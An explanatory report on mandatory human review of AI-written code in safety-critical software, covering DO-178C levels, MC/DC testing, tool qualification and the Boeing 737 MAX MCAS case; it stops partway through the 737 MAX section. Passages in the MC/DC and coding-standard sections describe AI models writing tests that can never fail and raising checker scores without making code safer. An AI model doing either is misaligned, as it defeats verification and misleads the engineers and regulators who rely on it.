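# Which software must keep mandatory human review: safety-critical systems and shared libraries

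## What mandatory review means and how critical software is graded

Mandatory human review means that a named, competent person must examine a piece of software and accept it before anyone uses it. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear protection systems have worked under such rules for decades. For most other software, programmers review each other's changes only by custom. That custom is under strain because AI systems now write much of the new code at some large companies, faster than people can read it. The question is which software must still have mandatory review and which can go into use on other evidence.

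Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, says in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, according to its *When AI builds itself*.

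Both companies report on themselves, and both sell AI coding tools. Pichai does not explain how Google counts. Anthropic says its figure covers lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude, while its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code. Fortune (2026) reported an outside estimate, from a study in the journal *Science*, that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. The study covered a much wider population of programmers and an earlier period, so it does not refute the company figures, but it suggests that they are a poor guide to programming in general.

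The volume of code matters as much as the share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are close to the right measure of a reviewer's workload, since somebody has to read them. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

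### Four acts called review

Programmers use "review" for at least four different acts. Suppose a program keeps a train's doors locked while the train is moving.

*Reading the code* means that a colleague looks through the source text for mistakes, such as a reversed comparison or a case the programmer forgot. In its software engineering requirements, NASA (2022) calls this peer review or inspection and defines it as a visual examination to find anomalies. Machines can also read code. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on Claude goes through proposed changes before they merge.

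*Verification* means checking that a piece of work meets its requirements. If the doors must stay locked above 3 km/h, the checker runs the program at speeds above and below that limit and records whether the doors stay locked. The checker may not need to read any code.

*Validation* is checking that the requirements are right for the real use. In the usual shorthand, which NASA also uses, verification ensures that "you built it right" and validation ensures that "you built the right thing". Somebody has to ask whether 3 km/h is a sensible limit, and what happens to passengers in a smoke-filled carriage when a broken sensor reports that a stationary train is still moving. A program that keeps the doors shut in that situation passes every test written against the requirement.

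*Acceptance* means that a named person signs for the software and takes responsibility for it afterwards, often based on evidence that other people gathered. A NASA project may obtain relief from almost any software requirement, but a designated authority must approve the relief and the responsible manager must formally accept the risk. If the relief affects human safety, the people who will bear the risk, or their official spokesperson and supervisors, must also agree to it.

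A rule that requires "review" without specifying which act it means can therefore be satisfied with very little effort. Pichai wrote that engineers approve Google's AI-generated code, which is a form of acceptance, but he did not specify whether they also read the code, tested it or questioned its purpose. Even NASA does not require anyone to read every line. Its project managers must hold peer reviews of requirements, plans and test procedures, but only of the code that the project's own plans name. In these reviews, reviewers must use a checklist or a formal reading technique, and the project must track each problem until it is resolved.

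### Who may do the checking

Competence here means the training and experience a person needs to judge a particular kind of work. It is harder to regulate than it looks. NASA requires project-specific training, and it requires that software for crewed spaceflight come from an organization rated at least Level 3 under CMMI, a widely used model for appraising how well organizations develop software. These requirements are reasonable proxies for competence, but meeting them does not establish that the person who signed for a given change understood it.

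Independence is separation between whoever made a piece of work and whoever checks it. The checker can be anyone from a colleague on the same team to a separate organization. In the strong form that NASA calls independent verification and validation, the checking organization is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers, so it chooses its own methods, decides what to examine, and has a budget that the project manager cannot cut.

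Testing is kept separate from development because a developer's misunderstanding can affect both the program and its tests. A programmer who thinks a 3 km/h limit is in miles per hour will write the wrong program and then a test that it passes. For this reason, NASA recommends that someone other than the developer design and run the most demanding tests of safety-critical code. The same concern applies when one AI model writes both a program and its tests, even in separate sessions.

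### From an imagined failure to required evidence

An assurance standard specifies the evidence a developer must produce before critical software is accepted. The standards differ greatly in detail, but they share the same reasoning, which starts with the machine and its surroundings and gets to the code late.

1. **Imagine the failure.** Hazard analysis is the study of how a system could cause harm. Engineers take each function and ask what follows if it does nothing, acts when it should not, or acts too late. The train doors could open at speed, or they could stay locked in a fire. Combinations count as well. The Code of Federal Regulations' *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, part of the US rules for large aircraft, has a definition for a hidden failure that becomes hazardous or catastrophic only when some other failure or event joins it.

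2. **Rate the harm.** US aviation engineers sort failures into five conditions: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The FAA's *AC 25.1309 1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, treats the depth of analysis separately for the milder conditions and jointly for the two worst.

3. **Assign a criticality level.** This is the grade that software receives according to the harm its failure could cause. NASA weighs five factors: how a system uses the software, how critical the system is to the agency's major programs, how far people depend on it, how complex it is and how much money is at stake. If several classes seem to fit, NASA tells projects to take the higher one. The engineering and assurance authorities have to agree on the result, and the agency's Chief Engineer settles disputes.

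4. **Derive the evidence.** A higher grade brings more work. For its top three classes NASA requires records that link each requirement to the design and the design to the code. For Class D, the next one down, the records link requirements to hazards, tests and known defects, with no compulsory trail into the code itself. Components that the agency marks as safety-critical carry extra duties whatever their class. One is a test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. If the doors open only when the train is stationary *and* the driver has pressed the release, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes the outcome. Another is a ceiling of 15 on the number of independent paths through a component, which keeps the code simple enough to test. A manager or technical authority has to justify any excess.

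5. **Derive the separation.** The last step is deciding how far the checker must stand from the maker. NASA requires fully independent verification and validation on its top category of projects, on some in the second category, and on any other project that a senior official selects. For software in Classes A to C it recommends, without requiring, that an organization outside the development team plan, conduct and approve the formal tests.

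An error early in this sequence carries through to the end. If the hazard analysis misses a failure, the software receives too low a grade, and the checkers may do everything required for that grade and still leave the danger in place.

### Five grading schemes

Which scheme applies depends mostly on the industry. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Ladkin, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, lists DO-178C for aircraft electronics, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and IEC 61508 for industrial process plants and much else, except medical devices. Medical-device software has its own standard, IEC 62304.

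| Scheme and its name for a grade | Field | Strictest to mildest | What the strictest grade stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, software level | Airborne software | A, B, C, D, E | A failure that would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
| IEC 61508, safety integrity level | Industrial protection systems and others | 4, 3, 2, 1 | The largest reduction of risk, typically where many people could die; no single harm defines the level |
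| ISO 26262, automotive safety integrity level | Road vehicles | D, C, B, A | Life-threatening or fatal injury, in a common driving situation that the driver can hardly control |
| IEC 62304, software safety class | Medical devices | C, B, A | Death or serious injury |
| NASA software class | The agency's own software | A, B, C, D, E, with F apart | Failure of software on which a crewed space mission depends |

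The letter grades for aircraft software run in the opposite direction from those for medical devices and cars. Level A in an aircraft means that a software failure can bring the aircraft down. Class A in a medical device means that a failure should injure nobody, and in a car, A is the mildest of the four safety grades. A buyer who hears that a component is "certified to A" needs to know which standard the seller is using to understand the grade.

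The schemes also measure different things, so reversing the order of the letters does not make the grades equivalent. ISO 26262 gives a potentially fatal failure a lower grade if it is dangerous only in rare situations or if most drivers could recover from it. The number in IEC 61508 describes how much a protective function must reduce a risk, so it depends on what other protection the plant has. NASA mostly sorts software by purpose. Its Class D includes airborne software from the two lowest levels of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Its Class F, for business and office computing, is not simply the lowest grade, because a defect there can affect safety, while Class E is not allowed to include safety-critical software.

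### Checking the output or qualifying the tool

Developers who use tools to produce software have always had to either check a tool's output every time or qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be trusted enough for its output to be used without a separate check. Hardly anyone reads the output of a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor. Ordinary developers rely on the compiler's long record, but in safety-critical work somebody has to justify that reliance.

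Checking output takes more work as the amount of output grows. Qualifying a tool takes a lot of work at the start, and the developer has to repeat at least part of it when the tool or its purpose changes, but each further line then adds little work. A company whose engineers merge eight times as much code as before has an obvious reason to want to qualify the tool instead.

When a NASA project uses a tool to generate source code automatically, it must both verify and validate the tool and put the generated code through the same standards and processes as hand-written code. The project must also set limits on where it may use generated code and monitor whether actual use stays within the plan. NASA assumes that every development tool contains defects, and it requires tools to be accredited, meaning officially accepted for a specific purpose.

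These requirements took effect in March 2022, and their wording fits a conventional code generator, which translates an engineer's model of a system into code by fixed rules. An AI coding model fits them less well. It can give different answers to the same request, its instructions are often loosely worded, and its supplier may replace it within months. Writing whatever code an engineer asks for is also too broad to count as a specific purpose. Qualification would need a fixed version, a narrow task and a way to measure errors on that task. Those limits would exclude most of what makes a general coding model appealing.

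Ladkin argued in July 2025 that code from a language model could not satisfy any of the standards he listed. He pointed to more than 50 documentation requirements for code under IEC 61508 alone, and thought no human assessor would believe a model's claim to have met them. This is one specialist's informed opinion, posted to a mailing list. His argument is strongest against a developer who offers the model's own claims as evidence. It is much weaker against a team that lets a model draft the code and then builds the evidence itself, because that team checks the output. A team can also let an untrusted model write the code and rely on a separate checking tool, in which case the tool, rather than the model, needs to be qualified.

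### Why shared libraries usually have no level

A shared library is code that many programs use for a common task, such as compressing files or encrypting messages. Many shared libraries are open source, which means that anyone may read, copy and reuse them. A shared library rarely has a criticality level, because the level comes from a hazard analysis of a particular system in a particular use. The people who write a compression library do not know whether it will be used in a video game or in the ground station for a spacecraft.

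*Verification and Validation of the OS and certification package* (Tashakkor, 2024), a NASA talk, addresses this problem for the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. NASA classifies software by how a NASA system uses it and how critical that system is, so the kernel has no class until a project uses it in a specific system. NASA gives the example of an astronaut's iPod, whose software flies on a crewed spacecraft but is not Class A because the mission does not need it.

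Whoever adopts the library must therefore check it. A NASA project that uses an open-source component must verify and validate it to the same level as a similar component written for the purpose. The project must also plan for future support and assess defects that others report, and NASA calls for code audits where those defects are critical. Medical-device makers have comparable duties for software of unknown provenance (SOUP). ISO 26262 contains one exception to this pattern. It lets a supplier develop a component for an assumed use, and the car maker must then confirm that the assumption holds.

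Letting each adopter grade a library is sensible for any one product, but it doesn't account for reach, the number and kind of systems that a defect in one component can affect. Each adopter considers what the library could do to its own system, and most correctly conclude that it could do little harm. If ten thousand companies conclude this about the same library, none has a duty to examine it closely, even though one defect could disable all their products on the same day.

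## Flight software under DO-178C

DO-178C is the assurance standard for software on civil aircraft. RTCA, a US standards organization, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, developed it together and published it in December 2011. The first edition appeared in 1982, and a complete rewrite in 1992 introduced the five software levels still in use. Regulators accept the standard as a way to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations, but it is not a law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it through *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, which covers software on type-certified aircraft, engines and propellers.

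The standard has a good safety record. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper Holloway wrote before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, reported that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Holloway also found that DO-178B, the edition that record is based on, gives little or no explanation of how each requirement contributes to safety. DO-178C adds little explanation, although a companion document now has a section on rationale. So a company that wants to replace human review with other evidence can't easily tell how much human review contributed to the record.

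### From failure condition to software level

DO-178C follows a separate safety assessment, in which engineers classify each failure condition. That classification sets the level of any software that could cause the failure. Each level has a list of objectives, or results the developer must demonstrate, some of them with independence. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

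| Level | Failure condition | Typical effect | Objectives | Needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | A significant rise in crew workload, possibly with injuries | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | A slight rise in workload or some discomfort for passengers | 26 | 5 |
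| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | 0 |

Published counts vary slightly. Holloway counted 63 objectives at level C, and a common tally of the objectives that need independence is three lower at each level from A to D (30, 18, 5 and 2). Annex A of the standard has the exact figures. In every count, the number of objectives that need independence falls steeply between levels A and C, while the total number of objectives hardly changes until level D, where it drops by more than half.

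Rapita Systems also lists a permitted failure rate for each failure condition. For catastrophic failures, it is one in a billion, measured per flight hour. Nobody could demonstrate that rate by running the software, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. DO-178C relies instead on evidence about how people specified, built and checked the software.

Much of this evidence is indirect. Holloway sorted the 71 objectives for level A by their role in an argument that the software is correct. Only 21 objectives, such as the one that the finished program complies with its requirements, belong to the main argument. Another 14 set the context, and the other 36, including test coverage, give reasons for confidence in the main argument. A program can be correct even if its tests missed part of it, but thorough tests give people a better reason to believe that it is.

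The software level depends on the aircraft as well as the function. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, the same failure would normally put the software at level A.

In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C for the FAA. They list the separate safety process and the system requirements as foundations of the standard. Setting the software level too low undermines all the later work, a problem that the Boeing 737 MAX made widely known.

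### A flight-control function at level A

For example, a small function might return control from the autopilot to the pilot. It disconnects the autopilot if two sensors both measure a hard push on the control stick, or if the pilot presses a release button. If the safety engineers conclude that an autopilot that stays engaged near the ground could cause a crash and kill everyone on board, the failure condition is catastrophic and the software is level A.

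The developers write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. People who did not write the requirements review both. They check that the high-level requirements match what the aircraft system needs, are consistent with each other, and are testable. "A hard push" is not testable because it gives no number. A good reviewer would also notice that pushing the stick does nothing if one sensor is broken, and would ask the system engineers whether the button is enough in that case.

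Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, carried out such a review at level B for software that steers a drone away from other aircraft. They first wrote the requirements in Alloy, a formal language whose analyzer searches for cases that break a stated rule. The analyzer found that the software could identify a threat without starting an avoidance maneuver. The team rewrote two requirements and added two more, and the analyzer then found no counterexample within the limits of its search. A reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then went through 16 of them with a checklist and still recorded defects, including a requirement that nobody could verify. Although this was a university case study and the team did not complete the integration phase, it is a useful example of a person finding problems after an automated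 check had passed.

Once the programmer has written the code, someone else compares it with the low-level requirements and the design. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists this step as "Reviews and Analyses of Source Code". In DO-178C, an analysis is a repeatable examination, such as checking that the code follows a coding standard, and a tool can often perform it. A review is a qualitative judgment. For the disconnect function, the reviewer would confirm that the code requires a reading from both sensors and that the limit is in the right units.

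The developers also keep records that link each system requirement, in both directions, to the high-level requirements, the low-level requirements, the code and the tests. They can use these records to find requirements that have no code and code that has no requirement. At level A, somebody has to explain or remove any code that has no requirement. This matters for AI-written code because a language model may add checks and branches that no requirement mentions.

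The tests also come from the requirements. They include ordinary cases, such as a push just above the limit, and robustness cases, such as a physically impossible sensor reading. Two objectives apply only at level A. One requires someone to separately verify any instructions the compiler adds that correspond to nothing in the source code, since a person who reads only the source code would never see them. The other requires the tests to meet a stricter measure of how thoroughly they exercise the code.

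### Modified condition/decision coverage

Coverage measures which parts of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. NASA also uses this criterion.

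The disconnect function has the form (A and B) or C, where the letters are conditions, not software levels. A means that the first sensor measures a hard push, B that the second sensor does, and C that the pilot is pressing the button. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: first sensor | B: second sensor | C: button | Autopilot disconnects |
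|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A but have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. According to LDRA, another seller of verification tools, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With six conditions, that is at least 7 tests instead of 64.

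Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy level B, because they make the decision come out both ways. But code that left out the button entirely would pass both of them, and test 4 would catch the mistake.

MC/DC does not catch every mistake. Suppose the programmer writes "exclusive or" instead of "or", so that the autopilot disconnects when the pilot pushes the stick or presses the button, but not when the pilot does both. This faulty program passes all four tests, which achieve full MC/DC on it. It fails only when both sensors measure a push while the pilot is pressing the button, and a frightened pilot might well push and press at the same time.

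*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a standard reference on MC/DC, was written for NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the FAA. It describes a five-step procedure that an analyst or certification authority can use to evaluate a developer's MC/DC claim without a coverage tool.

AI can also write tests that can never fail. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes a test for a temperature conversion. The test gets its expected answer by running the same conversion it is supposed to check, so the two answers always agree. A coverage tool would still count the code as exercised. DO-178C guards against this with objectives on the correctness of test procedures and results, which someone independent must check at level A. That person needs to look at where the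 expected answers come from.

### The same function at level D

Now suppose the function is on a small drone, where a remote pilot has the same stick and button, and the safety assessment supports level D. The developers still write high-level requirements and check that they match the system requirements. They test the finished program against those requirements, including its response to abnormal inputs. They also control versions, record problems and changes, and have quality assurance staff confirm that they followed their plans.

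Holloway and Graydon built their reconstruction of the argument upward from level D. At that level, the argument connects the system requirements to the high-level requirements and those to the finished program, without most of the steps in between. The standard sets no objective at level D for reviewing the source code or for structural coverage. Low-level requirements and software architecture enter the argument at level C, and separate arguments about independence appear at levels B and A.

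A tester might check that the disconnect function turns the autopilot off when both sensors measure a push, turns it off when the pilot presses the button, and otherwise leaves it engaged. A program that ignores the second sensor can pass all three tests, and one faulty sensor could then turn the autopilot off in flight. Code review or MC/DC testing would probably catch this error, but level D requires neither.

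Even in aviation, a developer can put some software into use without anyone having read the code, and this was true before language models existed. DO-178C allows it at level D but not at level C, and the safety assessment determines which level applies to each function.

### Whether a tool can be the independent checker

LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* summarizes the standard's definition of independence as "Separation of responsibilities to ensure objective evaluation". For verification, someone other than the developer must do the checking, though a tool may do the equivalent of the human's work. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure that problems are corrected. The checker may work for the same company and report to the same manager as the developer, which is a much weaker separation than in NASA's independent verification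 and validation. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* refers developers to CAST-26, a position paper on verification independence from an international group of certification authorities.

The rule requires someone other than the person who wrote the code to write the tests based on low-level requirements. But that person may write the tests based on high-level requirements, on the grounds that developing those requirements is usually more collaborative.

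LDRA concludes that qualified tools can satisfy the independence requirement without separate staff. The definition partly supports this, but LDRA sells such tools, and the definition requires a tool to be equivalent to the human activity it replaces. Developers have to establish that equivalence for each objective. This is easy for a coverage analyzer, which counts exercised conditions more reliably than a person does, and repeating the count by hand adds little. A coding-rule checker is equivalent to human review for rules that can be stated precisely. Neither tool can check whether requiring both sensors to agree was a good idea.

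An AI model could replace a code reviewer only if it compared code with requirements as well as a competent person does. The developer would need evidence of this for the kind of code in question, and a list of faults the model happened to find would not be enough. A model also cannot count as a person other than the developer. The FAA's roadmap includes the principle that developers should treat AI as a computer or algorithm and keep responsibility with the people who design the system. The FAA wrote this mainly about AI on board aircraft, but it applies equally to a programmer's tools, so an engineer who has a model write both the code and the tests is the developer of both.

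Asking a colleague to produce the tests would satisfy the wording, but if the colleague uses the same model, the code and the tests may still share a misreading of the requirement. Developers would do better to have the colleague work out the expected results from the requirements, whatever tool then writes the test code.

### When a tool needs qualification

Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates work that the standard requires and if nobody verifies its output in the usual way. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes the trigger as an intention to rely on a tool's output without full manual verification.

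The work needed to qualify a tool depends on the software level and on the harm the tool could do if it were faulty. A faulty code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, while a faulty checker can only miss an error that already exists. A faulty checker does more harm, though, if the developer has relied on its results to skip other work. DO-178C uses these factors to assign one of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

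| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software, such as source code | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its results also justify dropping other checks or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-330, a companion document from 2011, sets out what each level involves. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that uses mathematical methods to search C code for errors, lists what the program's developers would need before an aircraft project could rely on it: a document that states what the tool should do and where its coverage ends, a plan for verifying the tool, a process for reporting and resolving its faults, and controls to ensure that engineers use only the qualified version. The survey describes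 a conflict between these controls and the rapid development of a research tool, since any release that changes the tool's capabilities may need a new qualification. A further supplement, DO-333, applies when a project uses such a tool to prove properties of code instead of testing for them.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

If a developer wanted to use a language model to write level A code without verifying the output, the model would have to be qualified at TQL-1. Its makers would have to provide requirements for the tool, a design that follows from them, and evidence that the tool's own code has passed checks almost as strict as those for level A flight software. But a language model's behavior comes from training, not from detailed requirements, and nobody can trace an individual parameter to a requirement.

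The FAA's roadmap describes this difficulty for neural networks installed on aircraft. In a conventional design, engineers derive each lower-level requirement from the one above and can explain how they connect. The FAA says those links are broken in a trained network. It was discussing AI as part of the product, but the evidence for a TQL-1 tool would have the same gap.

Frequent updates add to the difficulty. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a project may reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the qualification level and the tool's records, operating environment, requirements and version all stay the same. If the tool changes, an impact analysis determines how much of the qualification the developer must repeat, and the developer must prove that the old evidence still applies. A company could keep the version fixed by freezing a model and running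 it on its own computers, but the model would still lack traceable requirements.

The formal requirements are much lower for a model that only reviews code. It cannot introduce an error directly, so it would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 at levels A and B if the developer uses its verdict to skip other work. At TQL-5, the user has to show that the tool meets its stated requirements but does not have to examine how it was built. This works well for a coverage analyzer, whose job is clear and limited. For an AI reviewer, someone would have to state which errors the model will find and then confirm it by testing. No one can verify a requirement as broad as "finds most logic errors", but it might be possible to verify a narrower one, such as detecting mismatched units in a particular style of code.

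Seres, whose company sells AI software for checking development records, wrote in September 2025 that qualification under DO-330 was "currently not feasible for LLMs". He recommends that developers track everything a model generates and record whether a person has reviewed it. This view favors his company's product, which prepares material for human review, but it is consistent with the structure of the standard. Models have improved considerably since then, but better output does not remove the main obstacles, which concern evidence about the tool.

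### What regulators say about AI as a development tool

Developers can avoid qualifying a tool by checking its output. EASA (2026) confirmed this for AI in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The agency wrote of tools used by approved organizations: "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". An organization that relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

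This argument is older than language models. QinetiQ, a British defense and technology company, made it in a comment to EASA about code generators under DO-178B. It said that a generator needs qualification only if nobody verifies its output the way they would verify a human programmer's work. Under this reading, AI-written code is acceptable at any level if the developer meets all of that level's requirements, which include independent review of the source code at level A but might not require anyone to read the code at level D.

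EASA's paper does not define "fully", which could mean every check that applies at the software's level or something stricter. A manufacturer also could not treat the paper as approval, because it is a discussion paper and its important sentence uses "may". The safest course would be to agree with the agency on what "fully" means before the project starts.

In its AI roadmap, the FAA warns that AI-generated content can be inaccurate, misleading or false. It holds companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance, however they created the material. This passage covers AI used as a tool and does not specify how much checking is enough.

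NASA is stricter about generated code, because its rules require projects to verify and validate the tool even when they check its output. *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in NASA's software engineering handbook, lists the requirement on auto-generated source code among those it extends, but does not explain how to apply it to a language model. The topic also encourages assurance staff to use AI tools to find defects and gaps in test coverage, as long as they validate both the use of the tools and the results.

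### Guidance on AI inside the aircraft

Most official writing on AI in aviation covers AI that performs a function during flight or supports operations, such as a camera system that recognizes a runway. Ordinary code drafted by a language model is a different subject, because once compiled it works like any other code, and the model itself doesn't run on the aircraft. People who cite this guidance in arguments about AI coding tools should check which of the two it covers.

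The rest of EASA's September paper is mainly about AI in operational systems, as is the agency's main technical guidance, the AI Concept Paper. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on June 3, 2026, and invited comments until August 12. It described the issue as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation that may operate without a person present. It was still listed as a proposed issue in the September paper. Separately, in November 2025, EASA proposed draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act (NPA 2025-07).

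EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based standards organization, have been preparing a joint process standard, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. EASA's September paper does not mention it. A developer who wants to rely on it should first check with either organization whether a final edition is available.

The FAA's roadmap also focuses on AI in aircraft. It separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. The FAA expects developers to assure each new version of the first kind before release. It treats systems that keep learning as a research problem that may need new regulations.

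NASA's best-known advice on AI likewise mainly concerns AI in the product itself. Until agency policy develops further, NASA recommends that projects limit AI to applications that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. Elsewhere in the same guidance, NASA allows AI in safety-critical code if the project has examined its plan for development, training and testing, and can explain why it needs AI there. This is not a general ban on engineers using a coding assistant, and the rules on generated code are more relevant to code that an assistant drafts.

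### How AI-written code performs against coding standards

DO-178C requires developers to define a coding standard and follow it. A common choice is MISRA C++, a set of rules that began in the car industry. It excludes legal C++ constructions that are easy to get wrong, such as code that silently converts a negative number into a positive one.

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five free AI services to write C++ code that calculates checksums, which are small numbers used to detect corrupted data. The services were ChatGPT with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot. The three models with named versions date from 2024 and early 2025. Umer specified that the code should comply fully with MISRA C++, then ran a commercial checking tool on the results.

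None of the programs complied. Each contained between 13 and 67 violations in 52 to 69 lines of code. DeepSeek's had the fewest, but it did not compile. The totals exaggerate some of the problems. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of sample data, and several others were in code that only ran the demonstration. When Umer pointed out a violation in the checksum code itself, ChatGPT corrected it. The study is weak evidence of current error rates, because it covers one task and one prompt per service and the models are now well out of date. It does show that code still needs to be checked for compliance even when the prompt asks for it.

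More recent work makes the comparison with human programmers less clear. *Generation and Verification* (2026) tested generated code on 822 examples from the production software of AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. In C, the engineers' code had 2.45 violations of the checkers' coding patterns per function, more than any of the generated versions, but in C++ it had the fewest, at 0.84. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) rejected some AI-written modules for breaking required MISRA rules, but the human reference code also produced violations when the checker included the shared header files.

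*Generation and Verification* warns against concluding that the AI code was safer. Its checkers recognize patterns and do not establish compliance with MISRA or correct behavior, so a model can improve its score by using constructions they recognize without making the code safer. The paper also notes that redundant code takes up memory and complicates timing analysis, both of which matter in a small onboard computer. In the autopilot example, a program could follow every coding rule and still disconnect on the reading of one faulty sensor. To find that fault, a reviewer has to compare the code with the requirement, or someone has to derive a test from the requirement and run it.

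## The Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320 recall

A reviewer who compares code with its requirement assumes that the requirement is right and that the safety assessment gave the software the right level. Both assumptions were wrong for a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after the function repeatedly pushed the nose down, killing 346 people. The software appears to have done what Boeing required.

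### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an older design with larger engines. Boeing's early tests and analysis showed that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to bring the nose back down.

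The US National Transportation Safety Board's September 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes how the original version of MCAS worked. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the measured angle stayed above the threshold, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

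The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. In its review of the aircraft before it returned to service, the FAA (2022) listed the reliance on a single sensor as a safety issue, along with MCAS's repeated commands and how far it could move the stabilizer.

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where air pushes less on the stabilizer and the software has to move it further for the same effect. The introductory letter to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), describes a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". JATR was a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

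### How Boeing classed the failure

Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which is two steps below catastrophic. DO-178C requires level C on that basis alone, but the code ran in the flight control computer, where a more critical function could have required a higher level.

Boeing gave the NTSB three reasons for the classification. Pilots would notice the stabilizer moving because the trim wheel would turn, the flight path would change or the controls would feel heavier. They could return to level flight with the control column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, they would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric trim.

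Boeing used a simulator to observe how test pilots responded to the failure. The engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. On a real aircraft, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on the accident flights therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, instead of the single one tested in the simulator.

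In March 2016, after deciding to revise MCAS for low speeds, Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazards in the simulator again and left the classification unchanged. The new evaluation still left out the sensor fault.

The table compares the four assumptions Boeing used with the NTSB's account of the accident flights, which draws on preliminary accident reports.

| Boeing's assumption | On the accident flights |
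|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognize the failure and can override it with the normal controls | Several warnings came at the same time, and neither crew immediately began the runaway stabilizer procedure |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | After switching off the electric trim, the Ethiopian Airlines crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level |
| Pilots immediately trim away heavy control forces | The Lion Air crew did not fully counter the last few inputs, and the Ethiopian Airlines captain only partly countered the first |
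| Trained crews follow the procedure they have memorized | The Ethiopian Airlines crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, but it was on again shortly before the crash |

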